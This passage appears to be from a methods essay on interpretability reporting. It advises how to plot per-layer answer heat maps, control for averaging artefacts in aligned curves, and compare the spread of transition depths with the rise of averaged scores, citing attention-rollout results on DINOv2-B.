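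A heat map with one row per input and one column per layer shows more than a histogram, including answers that appear at one layer and vanish at a later one. Sorting the rows by estimated depth produces a neat diagonal edge even from noise, so it is better to sort them by something known in advance, such as prompt length or the number of reasoning steps.

A paper that includes an aligned curve should plot the shared-ramp control on the same axes and give the number of inputs at each offset. It should also state whether the depths and the averaged scores came from the same activations.

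Other averaged quantities should be treated the same way. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* reports its test on the averaged attention pattern alongside the results for single inputs. The test is based on a coefficient that is lower when attention is more uniform. Across the layers of the image model DINOv2-B, this coefficient is between 0.19 and 0.78 for the averaged pattern, but between 0.43 and 0.94 for the median image.

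If there is room for only one extra number, it should be the number of layers between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the transition depths, reported next to the number of layers over which the averaged curve rises from 10% to 90%. If the two are about equal and the depths are reliable, differences in depth between inputs can explain the curve's slope on their own. If the depths span three layers but the curve takes ten to rise, most inputs must change gradually.
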